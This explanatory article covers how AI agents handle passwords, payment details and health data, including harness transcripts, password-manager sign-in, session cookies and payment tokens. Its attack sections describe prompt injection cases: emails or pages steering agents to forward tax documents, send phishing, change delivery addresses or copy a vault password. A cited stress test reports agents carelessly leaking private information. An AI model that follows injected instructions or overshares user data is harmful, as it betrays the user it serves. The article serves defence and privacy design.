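# How AI agents should handle passwords, payment details and health data that pass through third parties

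## What happens to a secret when an agent uses it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task for someone by calling tools to open web pages, fill in forms, run commands and read files, one step at a time. Many ordinary tasks require a secret (a value that would harm someone if the wrong party learned it), such as a password to sign in, a card number to pay, or symptoms for a medical form. People usually intend the secret only for the website that needs it, but several other parties commonly receive it on the way, including the company that runs the model, and some of them keep it. How an agent should handle a secret depends largely on whether the model must read it or it only has to reach its destination, which people seldom consider before typing it in.

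### The loop and the transcript

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that runs its tool calls and controls what text it receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in enough detail to trace a value through it. The harness combines the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

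The growing record is the transcript. Each request contains the previous one in full, with new material at the end, because Codex does not rely on the provider (the company whose computers run the model) to keep anything between requests. If a tool result at step 3 of a 20-step task contains a password, the harness sends that password to the provider 17 times, in requests 4 through 20. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers once. If the user then sends another message, the harness sends the old messages and tool calls again with it.

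When the transcript nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step known as compaction. This does not reliably remove secrets, because the summary can repeat a password that still looks useful, and compaction cannot undo requests already sent. Sending a secret many times doesn't necessarily mean the provider stores it. Codex resends everything partly so that OpenAI can serve customers who have opted out of data storage. For other customers, how long the provider keeps the transcript also matters, most of all for health data.

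A secret can reach the model provider without the user typing it. *SlotGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering transcripts before they leave the user's computer, describes a credential that appears in ordinary tool output, is added to the text sent to the provider and stays there in later turns. Chen, Zhang and Liu (2026) examined 17,022 add-ons for agents in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* and traced 73.5% of the vulnerabilities they found to debug logging. A programmer adds a line that prints a key while testing, and the agent framework passes the program's printed output to the model.

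### Booking an appointment

Suppose a patient asks an agent to book a clinic appointment. The booking requires the patient's password for the clinic's portal, card details for a $40 deposit, and the reason for the visit, which is panic attacks. The patient types all three into the chat.

The harness adds the password to the transcript and sends the transcript to the provider. The model then writes a tool call for a browser to type the password into the login field, so the transcript contains it twice. The browser sends the password to the clinic's website. If the browser runs on another company's servers rather than the patient's computer, that company receives the password too. The website checks the password and sends back a cookie, which gives access to the patient's account without the password until the session ends.

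The card number takes the same route to the payment page, where the clinic's payment processor may also receive it. The confirmation page comes back to the model as a tool result, which may include the last four digits and the cardholder's name.

The reason for the visit tends to end up in the most places because it is useful. The model uses it to choose between a general appointment and one with a mental-health specialist, and writes it into the form. The model may then repeat it in a calendar entry, the closing message to the patient, or the agent's memory (notes that some agents keep for later conversations).

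| Recipient | What reaches it if the patient types everything into the chat |
|---|---|
| Provider | All three values, again in every later request |
| Maker of a hosted tool | Whatever the model puts into calls to that tool: password and card number for a browser, perhaps the reason for a calendar |
| Clinic's website and its payment processor | The values the patient meant them to have |
| Logs of the harness and of each company above | Copies of requests and results, sometimes with the secrets still in them |
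| Agent memory | Whatever the model noted down, most likely the reason |

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, identifies six channels through which private data can leak: an agent's queries, the results it retrieves, the arguments it passes to tools, its messages to other agents, its memory and its final answer. With a chatbot that only answered questions, a filter on the final answer could prevent most leaks. The clinic agent's final answer might be "You are booked for Tuesday at ten", which reveals almost nothing, but the password is still in the provider's records and the harness's log.

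### What the model has to read

The clinic has to receive a password to check it, but the model doesn't need to see it. To sign in, the model needs only the information that the page has a login field and that a password for it exists. Software outside the model can fill in the characters, which don't affect any decision the model makes. The password is therefore a secret the agent only has to deliver, and so is the card number. The model should have the amount, and perhaps which of two cards the patient prefers, but it has no use for the digits. The panic attacks are a secret the agent has to read, because it can't pick the right kind of appointment without that information.

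Whether the model needs to read a value depends on the task. If the patient has already picked an appointment slot and the form only has an empty box marked "reason", software could paste in the text about panic attacks without the model seeing it. It therefore makes sense to check, for each value in each task, whether the model needs it or only the website does.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for API keys, which are roughly the passwords that programs use with each other. A key that a user pastes into a chat can end up in the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages, all of which engineers built to store and retrieve information. If the key never enters anything the model or its code can see, most of those copies are never made. The paper calls this part of the problem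 "eliminable by construction".

Their company, Corvic AI, makes a vault on this principle. The model names a service, and trusted software attaches the key to the request only if the request goes to that service's own address. In September 2026 the team ran 16 checks from inside the environment where the agent's code runs. A request to the code-hosting site GitHub succeeded although the code held no key. Three websites that echo back whatever they receive got no key, and the team found none in the program's settings or in 12 usual file locations. A connection to a different service failed because the vault put the key in a header, while the service expected it in the address. Sixteen checks by a vendor on its own product can't establish how often such a vault would fail in practice, but they do show that an agent can make an authenticated request without the model knowing the key.

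The title of that paper plays on the word "token", which causes a lot of confusion. For a language model, a token is a small piece of text that software turns into a number before the model processes it, and a pasted password becomes a few of these. In security, an access token or bearer token is a secret string that gives access to anyone who presents it, so it needs as much care as a password. A payment token is a substitute for a card number that works only within set limits, so that the real number can stay out of the transaction. Some privacy tools also use "token" for what is better called a placeholder, which the model sees in place of a secret and trusted software later replaces with the original.

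### Who should receive what

A secret to read does have to reach the model, and the provider with it unless the patient runs the model at home. Whether that is acceptable needs a different kind of test. Researchers who study privacy in agents often take theirs from contextual integrity, a theory by Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, and a flow is appropriate when it conforms to the norms of the social context it belongs to, such as healthcare, education or work. To state such a norm fully one has to fill in five parameters:

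- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about;
- the type of information;
- the terms of transmission, for example with consent, in confidence, for sale, or because the law requires it.

When the patient books directly, the patient is both sender and subject, the clinic is the recipient, the information is a symptom, and it is shared in confidence. Changing any one of these can make the flow inappropriate. Sending the symptom to the patient's employer instead would break the norm. If the clinic sells the symptom to an advertiser, it violates the confidence, even though the clinic was a proper recipient. And if the patient adds that a sister has the same condition, the sister becomes a second subject, and she hasn't agreed to any of this.

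The provider is a harder case. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* sets out a procedure for comparing a flow of information with its norms, which has three possible outcomes: the flow conforms, it breaches a norm, or no existing norm covers it. People have settled expectations about what a clinic's receptionist may hear but hardly any about a company whose computers process the booking, so the flow to the provider arguably belongs under the last outcome. The procedure then calls for evaluating how the practice affects the people involved, what it does to values such as autonomy and fairness, and whether it serves the purposes of the context. On the purposes of healthcare, Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear their information will reach the wrong parties may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their health and sometimes other people's.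 By that standard, a provider that processes the symptom, returns the booking and keeps nothing looks acceptable, and a provider that mines the symptom for advertising does not.

That verdict depends on what the recipient does with the information, which is awkward to express with the five parameters. Nissenbaum says her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add use as another parameter, and that she is increasingly persuaded.

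*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) considers health details that a user shared to get health advice and that later become available in a professional setting. The booking agent could cause this without anyone breaking in and without reading anything it lacked permission to read. It could save a note about the patient's panic attacks in its memory, then mention them a month later when drafting an email to the patient's manager about workload.

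Researchers disagree about whether contextual integrity is adequate for agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may work in many contexts at once and turn a single instruction into actions on several services, which makes the relevant norms hard to identify in advance. Some researchers would discard the theory, while others would keep its intuition and change how people apply it. The clinic example supports keeping it, because the norms between patient and clinic are still clear and the uncertainty is about the companies in between.

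Data minimisation is an older and blunter principle. Lahjouji and Colaco summarise it from data-protection law as collecting, retaining and disclosing no more than a stated purpose requires. Nissenbaum refuses to equate privacy with minimisation, since on her account a flow that fits its context does not reduce privacy. An agent needs both principles. Under contextual integrity, the clinic is a proper recipient of "panic attacks", and minimisation is the reason not to attach five years of therapy notes. For the password, minimisation is almost enough by itself, because the provider can run the booking without the password and so should not get it.

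### Records, carelessness and attack

Harm can happen in different ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another. An honest provider may run the model as promised and misuse nothing, but still store the transcript, where an intruder, an employee with access or someone with a court order can obtain it. Better behaviour by the model would not help, because the provider receives the transcript before the model does anything. The only remedies are to send less or to keep the transcript for a shorter time. Kenney and colleagues note that in June 2024 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored and advised them to replace their credentials. The disclosure does not establish that the intruders took or used every secret.

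A careless agent can leak private information without an attacker or a breach. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents 117 everyday tasks in a workspace of personal apps. Each task specified items the agent's message had to include and items it had to leave out. In one illustration, the user asks the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, and the agent includes the personal shopping too. Twelve of the 15 agents leaked something in more than half of the tasks, and the average leak rate was 67.9%.

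Those figures come from a stress test, so they don't estimate how often agents leak in real use. Goel and Gurevych, who use that term, generated the tasks with a search that favoured scenarios in which other models finished the job and leaked. The gap between agents is more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of tasks and included everything required in 81.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 98.3% and included everything required in 96.6%. So an agent that can do the job may still share information it should leave out. The booking agent would make this mistake if it wrote "panic attacks, 10 am" in a calendar that the patient's colleagues can see.

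In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file so that the agent acts against its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical case in which a user asks for a summary of unread mail, one of the emails contains an instruction to forward tax documents to the attacker's address, and the agent obeys it. This can work because the model receives the user's request and the attacker's email as text in the same transcript. On the clinic errand, a patient review might contain an instruction to copy the booking details into a feedback form. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) classes prompt injection as a violation of contextual integrity. That description fits well here, since the recipient is a stranger and the patient did not agree to share the details this way.

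OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Defences have improved a lot since. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark for such attacks. Even at such low success rates, some attacks may still get through, because an attacker who plants text on a page that thousands of agents visit gets thousands of tries.

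An injected instruction cannot make the model repeat a password it never saw. But the agent is still signed in to the portal, so an attacker who steers it can have it cancel the appointment or copy out test results. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their vault. They score risk using expert judgement, and on their scale the vault lowers the risk from a pasted secret from 25 to 4, but lowers the risk from prompt injection only from 25 to 12, and from a connection with more permissions than it needs only from 20 to 15. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out when a task doesn't need an account, and otherwise to limit its access to the sites it needs. In this case, the patient would give the agent access to the clinic's portal but not to their email.

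## Passwords: signing in without showing the model the password

An agent needs to deliver a password but doesn't need to see it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced ways to sign an agent in without putting the password in the transcript. Anthropic's method uses the password manager 1Password to fill in the login form on the user's Mac. With OpenAI's, the user types the password into a special form, which sends it to a browser on OpenAI's computers. If both work as the companies describe, the model never receives the password. But the agent still has an open session on the website, and whoever controls that session can do most of what the password would allow.

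### 1Password for Claude

A password manager keeps a person's passwords in an encrypted vault and fills them into websites. Constantin (2026), in *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords*, reported the launch of 1Password's integration with Claude on 16 July 2026. It involves four programs on the user's Mac: the 1Password and Claude desktop apps, and a browser extension (a small program that runs inside the browser) for each. Suppose the patient from the clinic example has saved the portal's login in 1Password and asks Claude to book the appointment.

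Before Claude can request anything, the two desktop apps have to pair. Developers sign their apps with a cryptographic key, and macOS can use the signature to check who published an app and whether anyone has altered it. 1Password accepts requests only from an app that has a valid signature, an identity on its list of trusted partners, and proof that Anthropic's verified developer team published it. The patient then confirms a prompt that names the app and the 1Password account it may make requests against. 1Password saves the pairing, so the patient does this once per account.

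Pairing alone doesn't give Claude any passwords. 1Password treats each run of the agent separately. (It calls a run an "agent session", which is unrelated to the session a website opens after login.) When a run starts, the Claude app gives 1Password an identifier for it, and 1Password creates keys tied to that identifier. Every later request must include proof of possession of those keys, and other runs can't see a login that the patient approves for one run. 1Password can't tell the runs apart on its own, so it relies on the Claude app to label them accurately.

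At the clinic's login page, Claude sends 1Password a description of what it wants, such as to sign in to the site, and can add a short reason. 1Password treats this text as an unverified claim. It uses the text to search for matching logins and shows it to the patient as plain text, so no wording can release a password or imitate 1Password's interface. This matters because a prompt injection could change what the agent asks for. The approval prompt appears in the desktop app rather than on the web page, where the agent might be able to click it. The patient can approve the suggested login, choose a different one, add others or refuse. According to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, the patient confirms the choice with biometrics, such as a fingerprint.

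The login then travels from 1Password's desktop app to its browser extension through a relay on the same Mac. The app and the extension authenticate each other and encrypt every message, so the relay can't read them. The extension keeps the login encrypted in memory and never writes it to disk. It deletes this copy when the agent reports the task complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours at the latest. 1Password records each approval in the account's usage history.

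The extension fills a login only into a page that matches a website saved with that login. If an attacker lured Claude to a copy of the clinic's portal at another address, the extension would not fill in the password there. If a login page contains a frame loaded from another site, 1Password won't fill a login into the frame unless the frame's address also matches. 1Password concedes that a malicious subdomain, or a compromised part of the genuine site, could still expose the password.

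During sign-in, the password is briefly on the page in readable form, where an agent reading the page could see it. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains that agents view pages through screenshots made for people, a structure called the DOM made for scripts, and an accessibility tree made for assistive software. Dots usually hide a password in a screenshot, but a script can read the characters behind them in the DOM. So Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in the form, submits it and verifies that the submission happened. If the submission succeeded, the password has left the page by the time Claude looks again. If it failed, the extension clears every value it filled in before reporting the failure. Engadget's *You can now grant Claude access to your 1Password credentials* adds that 1Password scans the page after every fill for secrets that remain exposed.

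Claude receives some information about the logins the patient approved:

- the item's title in 1Password;
- the username or email address;
- the websites saved with the item;
- whether each request succeeded or failed.

Item titles are much less dangerous to reveal than a password but can still be private. Users choose their own titles, so an item named "therapy portal, second account" would put that phrase in the transcript unless the user renames it.

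1Password also has a feature called Agentic Mode, which removes its buttons and suggestions from a tab while Claude controls it. Otherwise Claude could click a suggestion and fill in a login that nobody approved. Agentic Mode turns on automatically, even for people who haven't set up the integration.

The scheme works only on a Mac, and 1Password lists passkeys (cryptographic keys that replace passwords) as unsupported. It may also fail on sites that use a "sign in with Google" button. It doesn't fill in payment cards, but a limited payment token is usually better for those. These gaps matter because users often give credentials directly to the AI app so that the agent doesn't stop in the middle of a task, as Wang (2025) observed in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*. A patient whose portal isn't compatible should sign in by hand and then let the agent continue.

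### ChatGPT's cloud browser

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes their laptop. In July 2026 OpenAI still said the browser could not sign in to websites. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*, it gained that ability on 25 August.

When the agent reaches a supported sign-in page, it pauses. A second AI model looks for signs of phishing or deception in the sign-in request and in the place where the patient's details would go. ChatGPT then shows the patient a secure form with the website's address and a preview of the page. The patient can inspect the live site before typing anything. The username and password go straight from the form to the remote browser. If the clinic also requires a security code, the patient enters that too. The agent then resumes in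 the signed-in session. OpenAI says the model can't see the username or password and ChatGPT doesn't store them.

Both companies try to keep the password from going to an impostor. 1Password compares the page's address with a saved one, a fixed rule that a page can't pass just by looking convincing. OpenAI relies on a model's judgement and then on the user's attention. A review model can detect that a page looks wrong even on a site the user has never visited, where there is no saved address to compare. It can also make mistakes, and OpenAI's page gives no error rate. Notebookcheck says the form supports password managers. If a manager checks the address of the page it fills, that address may be ChatGPT's rather than the clinic's, and the manager's own phishing protection would then not help much.

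OpenAI's cloud browser hides the password from the model, but the password still reaches a computer that OpenAI runs. With 1Password for Claude, the password goes from the user's Mac to the website and, according to 1Password and Anthropic, never passes through Anthropic's systems. OpenAI keeps the password out of the transcript, which removes most of the copies described earlier. But hiding it from the model doesn't keep it out of the remote machine's logs and memory, so the patient has to trust OpenAI to do that.

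OpenAI's earlier *ChatGPT agent* handles this more simply, by pausing at a login and asking the user to take over its virtual browser. The user types directly into the website. The agent sees pages through screenshots, and OpenAI captures none while the user is in control, so the agent doesn't see what the user types. Takeover can handle things a login form can't, such as an unusual security question. But the user has to spot a fake site without help. OpenAI also describes no step that clears the page afterwards, so it is safest to finish signing in before handing the browser back.

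Hiding the password doesn't protect the information in the account, because screenshots start again once the agent resumes. If the portal opens on a page of test results, the next screenshot will show them, and OpenAI keeps that screenshot until the user deletes the chat and then for up to 90 more days.

The cloud browser also lets the user take control when the agent gets stuck. OpenAI doesn't repeat the promise about screenshots for this newer version, so the secure form is the better place for a password.

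| | 1Password for Claude | Cloud browser's secure form | Takeover in ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters the password | 1Password, after the user approves | The user | The user |
| Where it is readable before the website gets it | The user's Mac | The user's device and OpenAI's remote browser | The user's device and OpenAI's remote browser |
| What guards against a fake site | A match with a saved address | A review model and the user | The user |
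| Where the session stays | The user's own browser | OpenAI's remote browser | OpenAI's remote browser |

The two approaches are starting to merge. On 22 October 2026, 1Password (2026) announced 1Password for Agents, which extends its method to other personal agents, including Meta's Muse, Grok Bot, Anthropic's Claude Duet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, which contains the cloud browser. The agent proves its identity with a digital key, the user approves the login on their own device, and 1Password fills in the login details. Not all of these connections were ready at launch, and an Anthropic executive said that 1Password would "soon" complete sign-ins for Claude Duet.

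The details differ between agents, so what holds for Claude on a Mac may not hold elsewhere. For Claude, 1Password promises a new prompt for each run and no standing approvals, but for the wider platform it says only that how often it asks "may vary by integration". The promises about where passwords travel also vary. For ChatGPT Work, the announcement promises that passwords "aren't exposed to the AI model", which leaves open whether they reach OpenAI's computers.

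Passwords probably have to pass through a third party if the agent's browser is remote. Wang describes how 1Password handled this in October 2025 for Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents. The user's device sends the password through an encrypted channel to a copy of 1Password's extension inside the remote browser, which fills in the form. Nobody in between can read the password, but it has to be readable on the remote machine when the extension fills it in.

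### How far the claim holds

Even when the model never sees the password, other parties can. The clinic's website has to receive it, and any script running on the login page can read it. 1Password lists this among the risks it accepts, and notes that a person signing in by hand runs the same risk. If an attacker has planted a script on the clinic's page, neither company's method protects the password.

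A compromised computer defeats the scheme too. 1Password says an attacker with administrator rights on the Mac, or who can run programs as the user, can interfere with its protections. Typing the password into OpenAI's form is no safer, because malware that records keystrokes would capture it before it left the laptop.

An attacker could also compromise the Claude app after pairing and use it to request logins under false pretences, but the user would still have to approve each release in a prompt that names the app. This protection depends on users reading the prompts, and someone who has approved 30 routine requests may well approve the next one without looking.

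Many websites also let a person reset a forgotten password through email, so an agent with access to the patient's inbox may be able to get into the portal without any login from 1Password. OpenAI warns about this with an example in which an agent reads the user's email while planning a dinner, and a malicious comment on a website directs it to fetch a password reset code and send it to an attacker. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists emailed one-time passwords among the credentials that agents handle. 1Password can fill in a one-time code without showing it to Claude, but only if the user keeps the code generator in 1Password. If the clinic emails the code and Claude retrieves it from the inbox, the code enters the transcript. Most such codes expire within minutes, so a code in an old transcript is less dangerous than a password.

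Most of the central guarantees rest on the companies' own statements. 1Password and Anthropic state that the password never enters Claude's context. The pause during filling appears to depend on Anthropic's software, since Claude has to stop reading. OpenAI states that it doesn't store the password and that its model can't see it. News coverage adds little evidence. For example, MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* attributes the description of the sign-in checks to OpenAI.

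An outsider could check parts of the Claude scheme fairly easily because the software runs on the user's own Mac. A researcher could save a made-up password, let Claude sign in to a test website, and search for that password in the text that leaves the computer. Kenney and colleagues tested their vault for API keys in a similar way. The researcher could also make the login fail on purpose, since a filled-in password is most likely to stay on the page after a failed login. The cloud browser is harder to check because only OpenAI, or an auditor it lets in, can see what the remote computer records.

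Guy Fischman, a researcher outside 1Password, reported that the browser extension's automatic sign-in to 1Password's own website trusted more of the company's web addresses than it needed to, including some whose content was hosted on other companies' marketing platforms. An attacker would have had to break into one of those platforms to exploit this, and 1Password says that didn't happen. The company fixed the problem in version 8.12.21 of the extension. The Claude integration requires 8.12.28 or later, so its users already have the fix. The report shows that outsiders find real faults in this software, but it covered a different feature from the one that fills in logins for Claude.

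### What an open session is worth

The cookie that the clinic's website sends back after login contains a long random string, and the browser attaches it to every request it makes to that site. The website treats any request with the cookie as coming from the patient, and normally doesn't ask for the password or security code again. As Notebookcheck points out, the cookie is therefore enough to get into an account without either one.

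This can make a session cookie more useful to a thief than the password while the session lasts. If the clinic requires a security code at login, the password alone won't let a thief in, but the cookie will because the session has already passed that check. The thief could then read test results, send messages to the doctor or cancel appointments. On a poorly designed site, the thief could also change the account's email address and reset the password through the new address. Unlike the cookie, the password still works after the session ends and may open accounts on other sites if the patient reused it.

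An attacker doesn't have to steal the cookie if they can trick the agent into using it. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 on tests in which the security company Zenity planted text on a web page and steered ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's AI browser, into misusing accounts where the user had already signed in. The agent sent phishing messages to the user's contacts in one case and changed the delivery address on a shopping account in another. Zenity also reported an attack on Claude's browser extension. It told OpenAI about its findings in January, and newer models resist such attacks much better, as the results for Claude Opus 5 suggest. The tests didn't examine OpenAI's or Anthropic's method of hiding passwords, which would have made no difference because the agent already had access to the accounts.

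A password manager can have an open session too, and it is probably the most valuable one a person has. Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser* showed that hidden instructions could make Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, copy a password out of an unlocked 1Password vault and take over the account. Zenity notes that a second login factor would have prevented the takeover, since the attacker couldn't have signed in with the new password alone. Saved passwords could still have been stolen, because the vault was already open.

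In *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, Hall and Sen (2026) responded for 1Password that the attack did not break its encryption and that the agent only did things a signed-in user could do. This is true, but it is a problem because the extension could not distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. 1Password added a setting that turns off automatic sign-in to the vault's website. Zenity objected that automatic sign-in was still on by default, so people who never open the settings remained exposed. The later Agentic Mode goes further, since 1Password says it limits an agent to the logins the user has approved. Engadget reported that it worked only with Claude at first, so users of other AI browsers still had to change the settings themselves.

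*What It Is, Not What It Says* traces this kind of trouble to the web's old assumption that a person performs each action and sees each page. It argues that checks on an agent must run outside the model, in code that a page's content can't influence. 1Password's address match and approval prompt meet that standard for signing in, but they don't cover what the agent does afterwards. 1Password says that once the session is open, the agent's behaviour is a matter for the company that makes the agent.

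The two systems keep the signed-in session in different places, and each has a drawback. Claude works in the patient's own browser, where the clinic's session may sit beside the patient's email and bank, and a hijacked agent might reach those too. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a similar option, an extension that lets the agent use sessions already open in Chrome. The cloud browser starts with no accounts and can use only those the patient has signed in to there. But its sessions sit on OpenAI's computers, carry over to later tasks, and remain usable while the patient's laptop is off. This separation benefits someone who keeps many accounts open at home, but the benefit shrinks over several months as the cloud browser collects sessions of its own.

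The website sets most of the limits on a session. The clinic decides how long the cookie lasts, and may ask for the password again before allowing a change of email address. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* recommends credentials that expire automatically, because a stolen one is then useful for a shorter time. 1Password's nine-hour limit applies to the extension's copy of the password, not to the session, and the website's cookie can outlast it by weeks.

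By default, OpenAI's agent also asks the user before it visits a new website, and it is designed to ask again before a booking or payment. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the cloud browser cryptographically signs its requests so that websites can verify that they come from ChatGPT. A clinic could use these signatures to let agents book appointments but not open test results, even in a valid session.

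The patient can also end the session once the appointment is booked. With Claude, the patient signs out of the portal in the browser. In ChatGPT, the patient can delete the clinic's cookies under the cloud browser's settings, and the next task will then need a new sign-in. Many sites also have a button that signs an account out on every device, so Notebookcheck goes too far in saying that the user can't sign the agent out from the website itself. That button is the better choice if the patient suspects that someone has copied the cookie, because deleting a cookie removes it from only one browser, and the website may go on accepting a copy until the session expires.

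## Payment details: replacing the card number with a limited payment token

Card tokenization lets a clinic collect a $40 deposit without receiving the patient's card number. A company stores the number in a vault, a heavily protected database, and issues a payment token in its place. The clinic submits the token, the company looks up the matching card, and the bank charges that card. The token might be limited to one merchant or one amount. The card industry used tokens long before AI agents, for example in contactless phone payments. In 2025 and 2026, payment and AI companies adapted them for agents.

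Some tokens are reference codes that only a payment processor (the company that handles a merchant's card payments) can interpret. Others are network tokens, which a card network such as Visa or Mastercard issues in the format of a card number. An agent can type a network token into the card field of an ordinary checkout page, but a reference code works only if the merchant's payment software accepts it.

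### A token for one deposit

OpenAI and the payment processor Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in 2025. Under its payment rules, *Delegate payment*, the company that runs the agent requests a token for each purchase. According to Adyen, another processor, the patient enters card details on the agent company's platform, the platform sends them to the processor, and the processor returns a token that only one merchant can use.

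The platform's request includes an "allowance", which sets the limits. If the patient books at 2 pm and the token should last an hour, the allowance contains:

- the clinic's merchant identifier;
- a maximum amount of 4000, because the protocol counts dollars in cents;
- the currency, US dollars;
- the identifier of this checkout;
- an expiry time of 3 pm;
- the reason "one_time", the only kind of use the protocol supports so far.

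If the clinic tries to charge $45, or $40 at 3:30 pm, the payment should fail. If the deposit has gone up to $45, the platform needs a new token, which is a good time to ask the patient again.

The clinic never receives the card number, but the agent's company may, because the Agentic Commerce Protocol lets it submit either the real number or a network token. The protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec* warns companies that connect to it directly that they will be handling card data. The number can still stay out of the transcript if the patient types it into a separate form.

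Stripe calls its limited token a shared payment token. In its guide *Process payment credentials from an agent*, "agent" means the company or application with the Stripe account, not the language model. That company stores the card with Stripe and creates a token with a maximum amount, an expiry time and a named seller. It can also tie the token to a specific cart and revoke it at any time. Stripe notifies the company when the seller uses the token, so the company can tell the patient that the payment went through.

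These limits help only if trusted software sets them. If the model could choose the seller and the amount itself, a prompt injection could make it request a $4,000 token for an attacker's shop, and the payment would pass every check because it matched the token. The harness should instead copy the limits from a purchase the patient has approved.

The protocol also provides fairly little evidence of that approval. A request can include the result of 3-D Secure, a check in which the bank asks the cardholder to confirm a payment, but it has no field for the patient's signature on what the agent is buying. If the patient disputes the booking, the clinic has to rely largely on the agent company's records.

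### Signed purchase mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) concentrates on that evidence. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the agent may do. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular items, and a Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the money that it may pay for them. Older explanations often describe three. FARIGATE, which makes software for checking mandates, notes that descriptions of version 0.1 had separate intent, cart and payment mandates.

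The clinic first signs a description of the checkout, which lists an appointment on Tuesday at ten and a $40 deposit due now. The agent prepares the Checkout Mandate and the Payment Mandate and sends them to a screen run by software that must not involve a language model (a "trusted surface" in AP2). The patient reviews and approves the purchase there. The agent then sends the signed Payment Mandate to the credential provider, the company that holds the patient's card. The provider checks the mandate and returns a payment credential, which the agent gives to the clinic with the Checkout Mandate.

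Both mandates contain a hash, a short string computed from the contents of the clinic's signed checkout. If anyone changes $40 to $400, the hash no longer matches. The clinic checks the purchase against the checkout it created, and its processor checks that the credential is meant for that checkout. AP2 requires ordinary, predictable code for these checks because it treats the agent itself as a potential attacker.

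The patient doesn't have to be present for the final approval. They can sign an "open" mandate in advance that allows, for example, a first appointment at this clinic this week with a deposit of up to $50. The mandate names the agent's cryptographic key, which the agent later uses to sign the specific purchase. The clinic and the credential provider check the purchase against the patient's constraints. AP2 recommends making the open mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

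AP2 also forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, since otherwise the agent could book two appointments with one approval. This rule is weaker than the hash check because it depends on the agent following it. A credential provider could enforce it by recording which mandates it has already accepted.

After the purchase, the clinic and its processor issue receipts that refer to the mandates, and anyone settling a dispute can check whether the receipts and mandates match. The strength of this evidence depends on who signed. AP2 accepts a signature made with the user's own credential, but it also lets merchants rely on a list of trusted agent companies. In that case, the clinic is relying on the company's claim that the patient agreed.

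AP2 relies on the credential provider to create the payment token and limit what it can pay for. If the provider returned a reusable card number instead, the agent would hold a dangerous secret even if every signature were valid.

### The card networks and ChatGPT Wallet

Mastercard (2025) launched Agent Pay in April 2025, with "agentic tokens" that build on the tokens it already used for contactless phone payments and cards stored by merchants. Mastercard says these tokens allow controls on individual transactions. Its separate specification for proof of consent, Verifiable Intent, is described by The Paypers as aligned with AP2 and able to confirm that the consumer approved the cart and the purchase. Pico (2026), in *Their Own Spec Names the Gap Commit Fills*, explains that Verifiable Intent links the card issuer to the user and the user to the agent, which proves only that the user authorised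 the agent, not that the agent is trustworthy. Pico's company sells a product to fill that gap, but the distinction is sound.

Visa announced in June 2026 that it was connecting its payment network to ChatGPT. The planned protections included spending limits, approval steps and a list of approved merchants (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026, *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT*).

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, is the clearest example of network tokens in an agent people can use. According to *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (Park, 2026), a Korean guide to the launch and its terms, the user types the card details once into a secure form that sends them to a payment processor. OpenAI receives a tokenized payment method and some details, such as the last four digits, but not the full number or the security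 code. This is stricter than OpenAI's secure form for passwords, which sends the password to OpenAI's own remote browser.

The agent prepares the user's order on the merchant's website and stops before payment. An approval screen then shows the merchant, items, total, card, delivery details and any recurring charge. In OpenAI's demonstration, the agent finds a gift set for $59.97 before tax and asks the user to approve a total of $66.30. The user approves with a fingerprint or face scan. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, and that OpenAI records what the user allowed the agent to buy. The agent enters the token on the merchant's checkout page.

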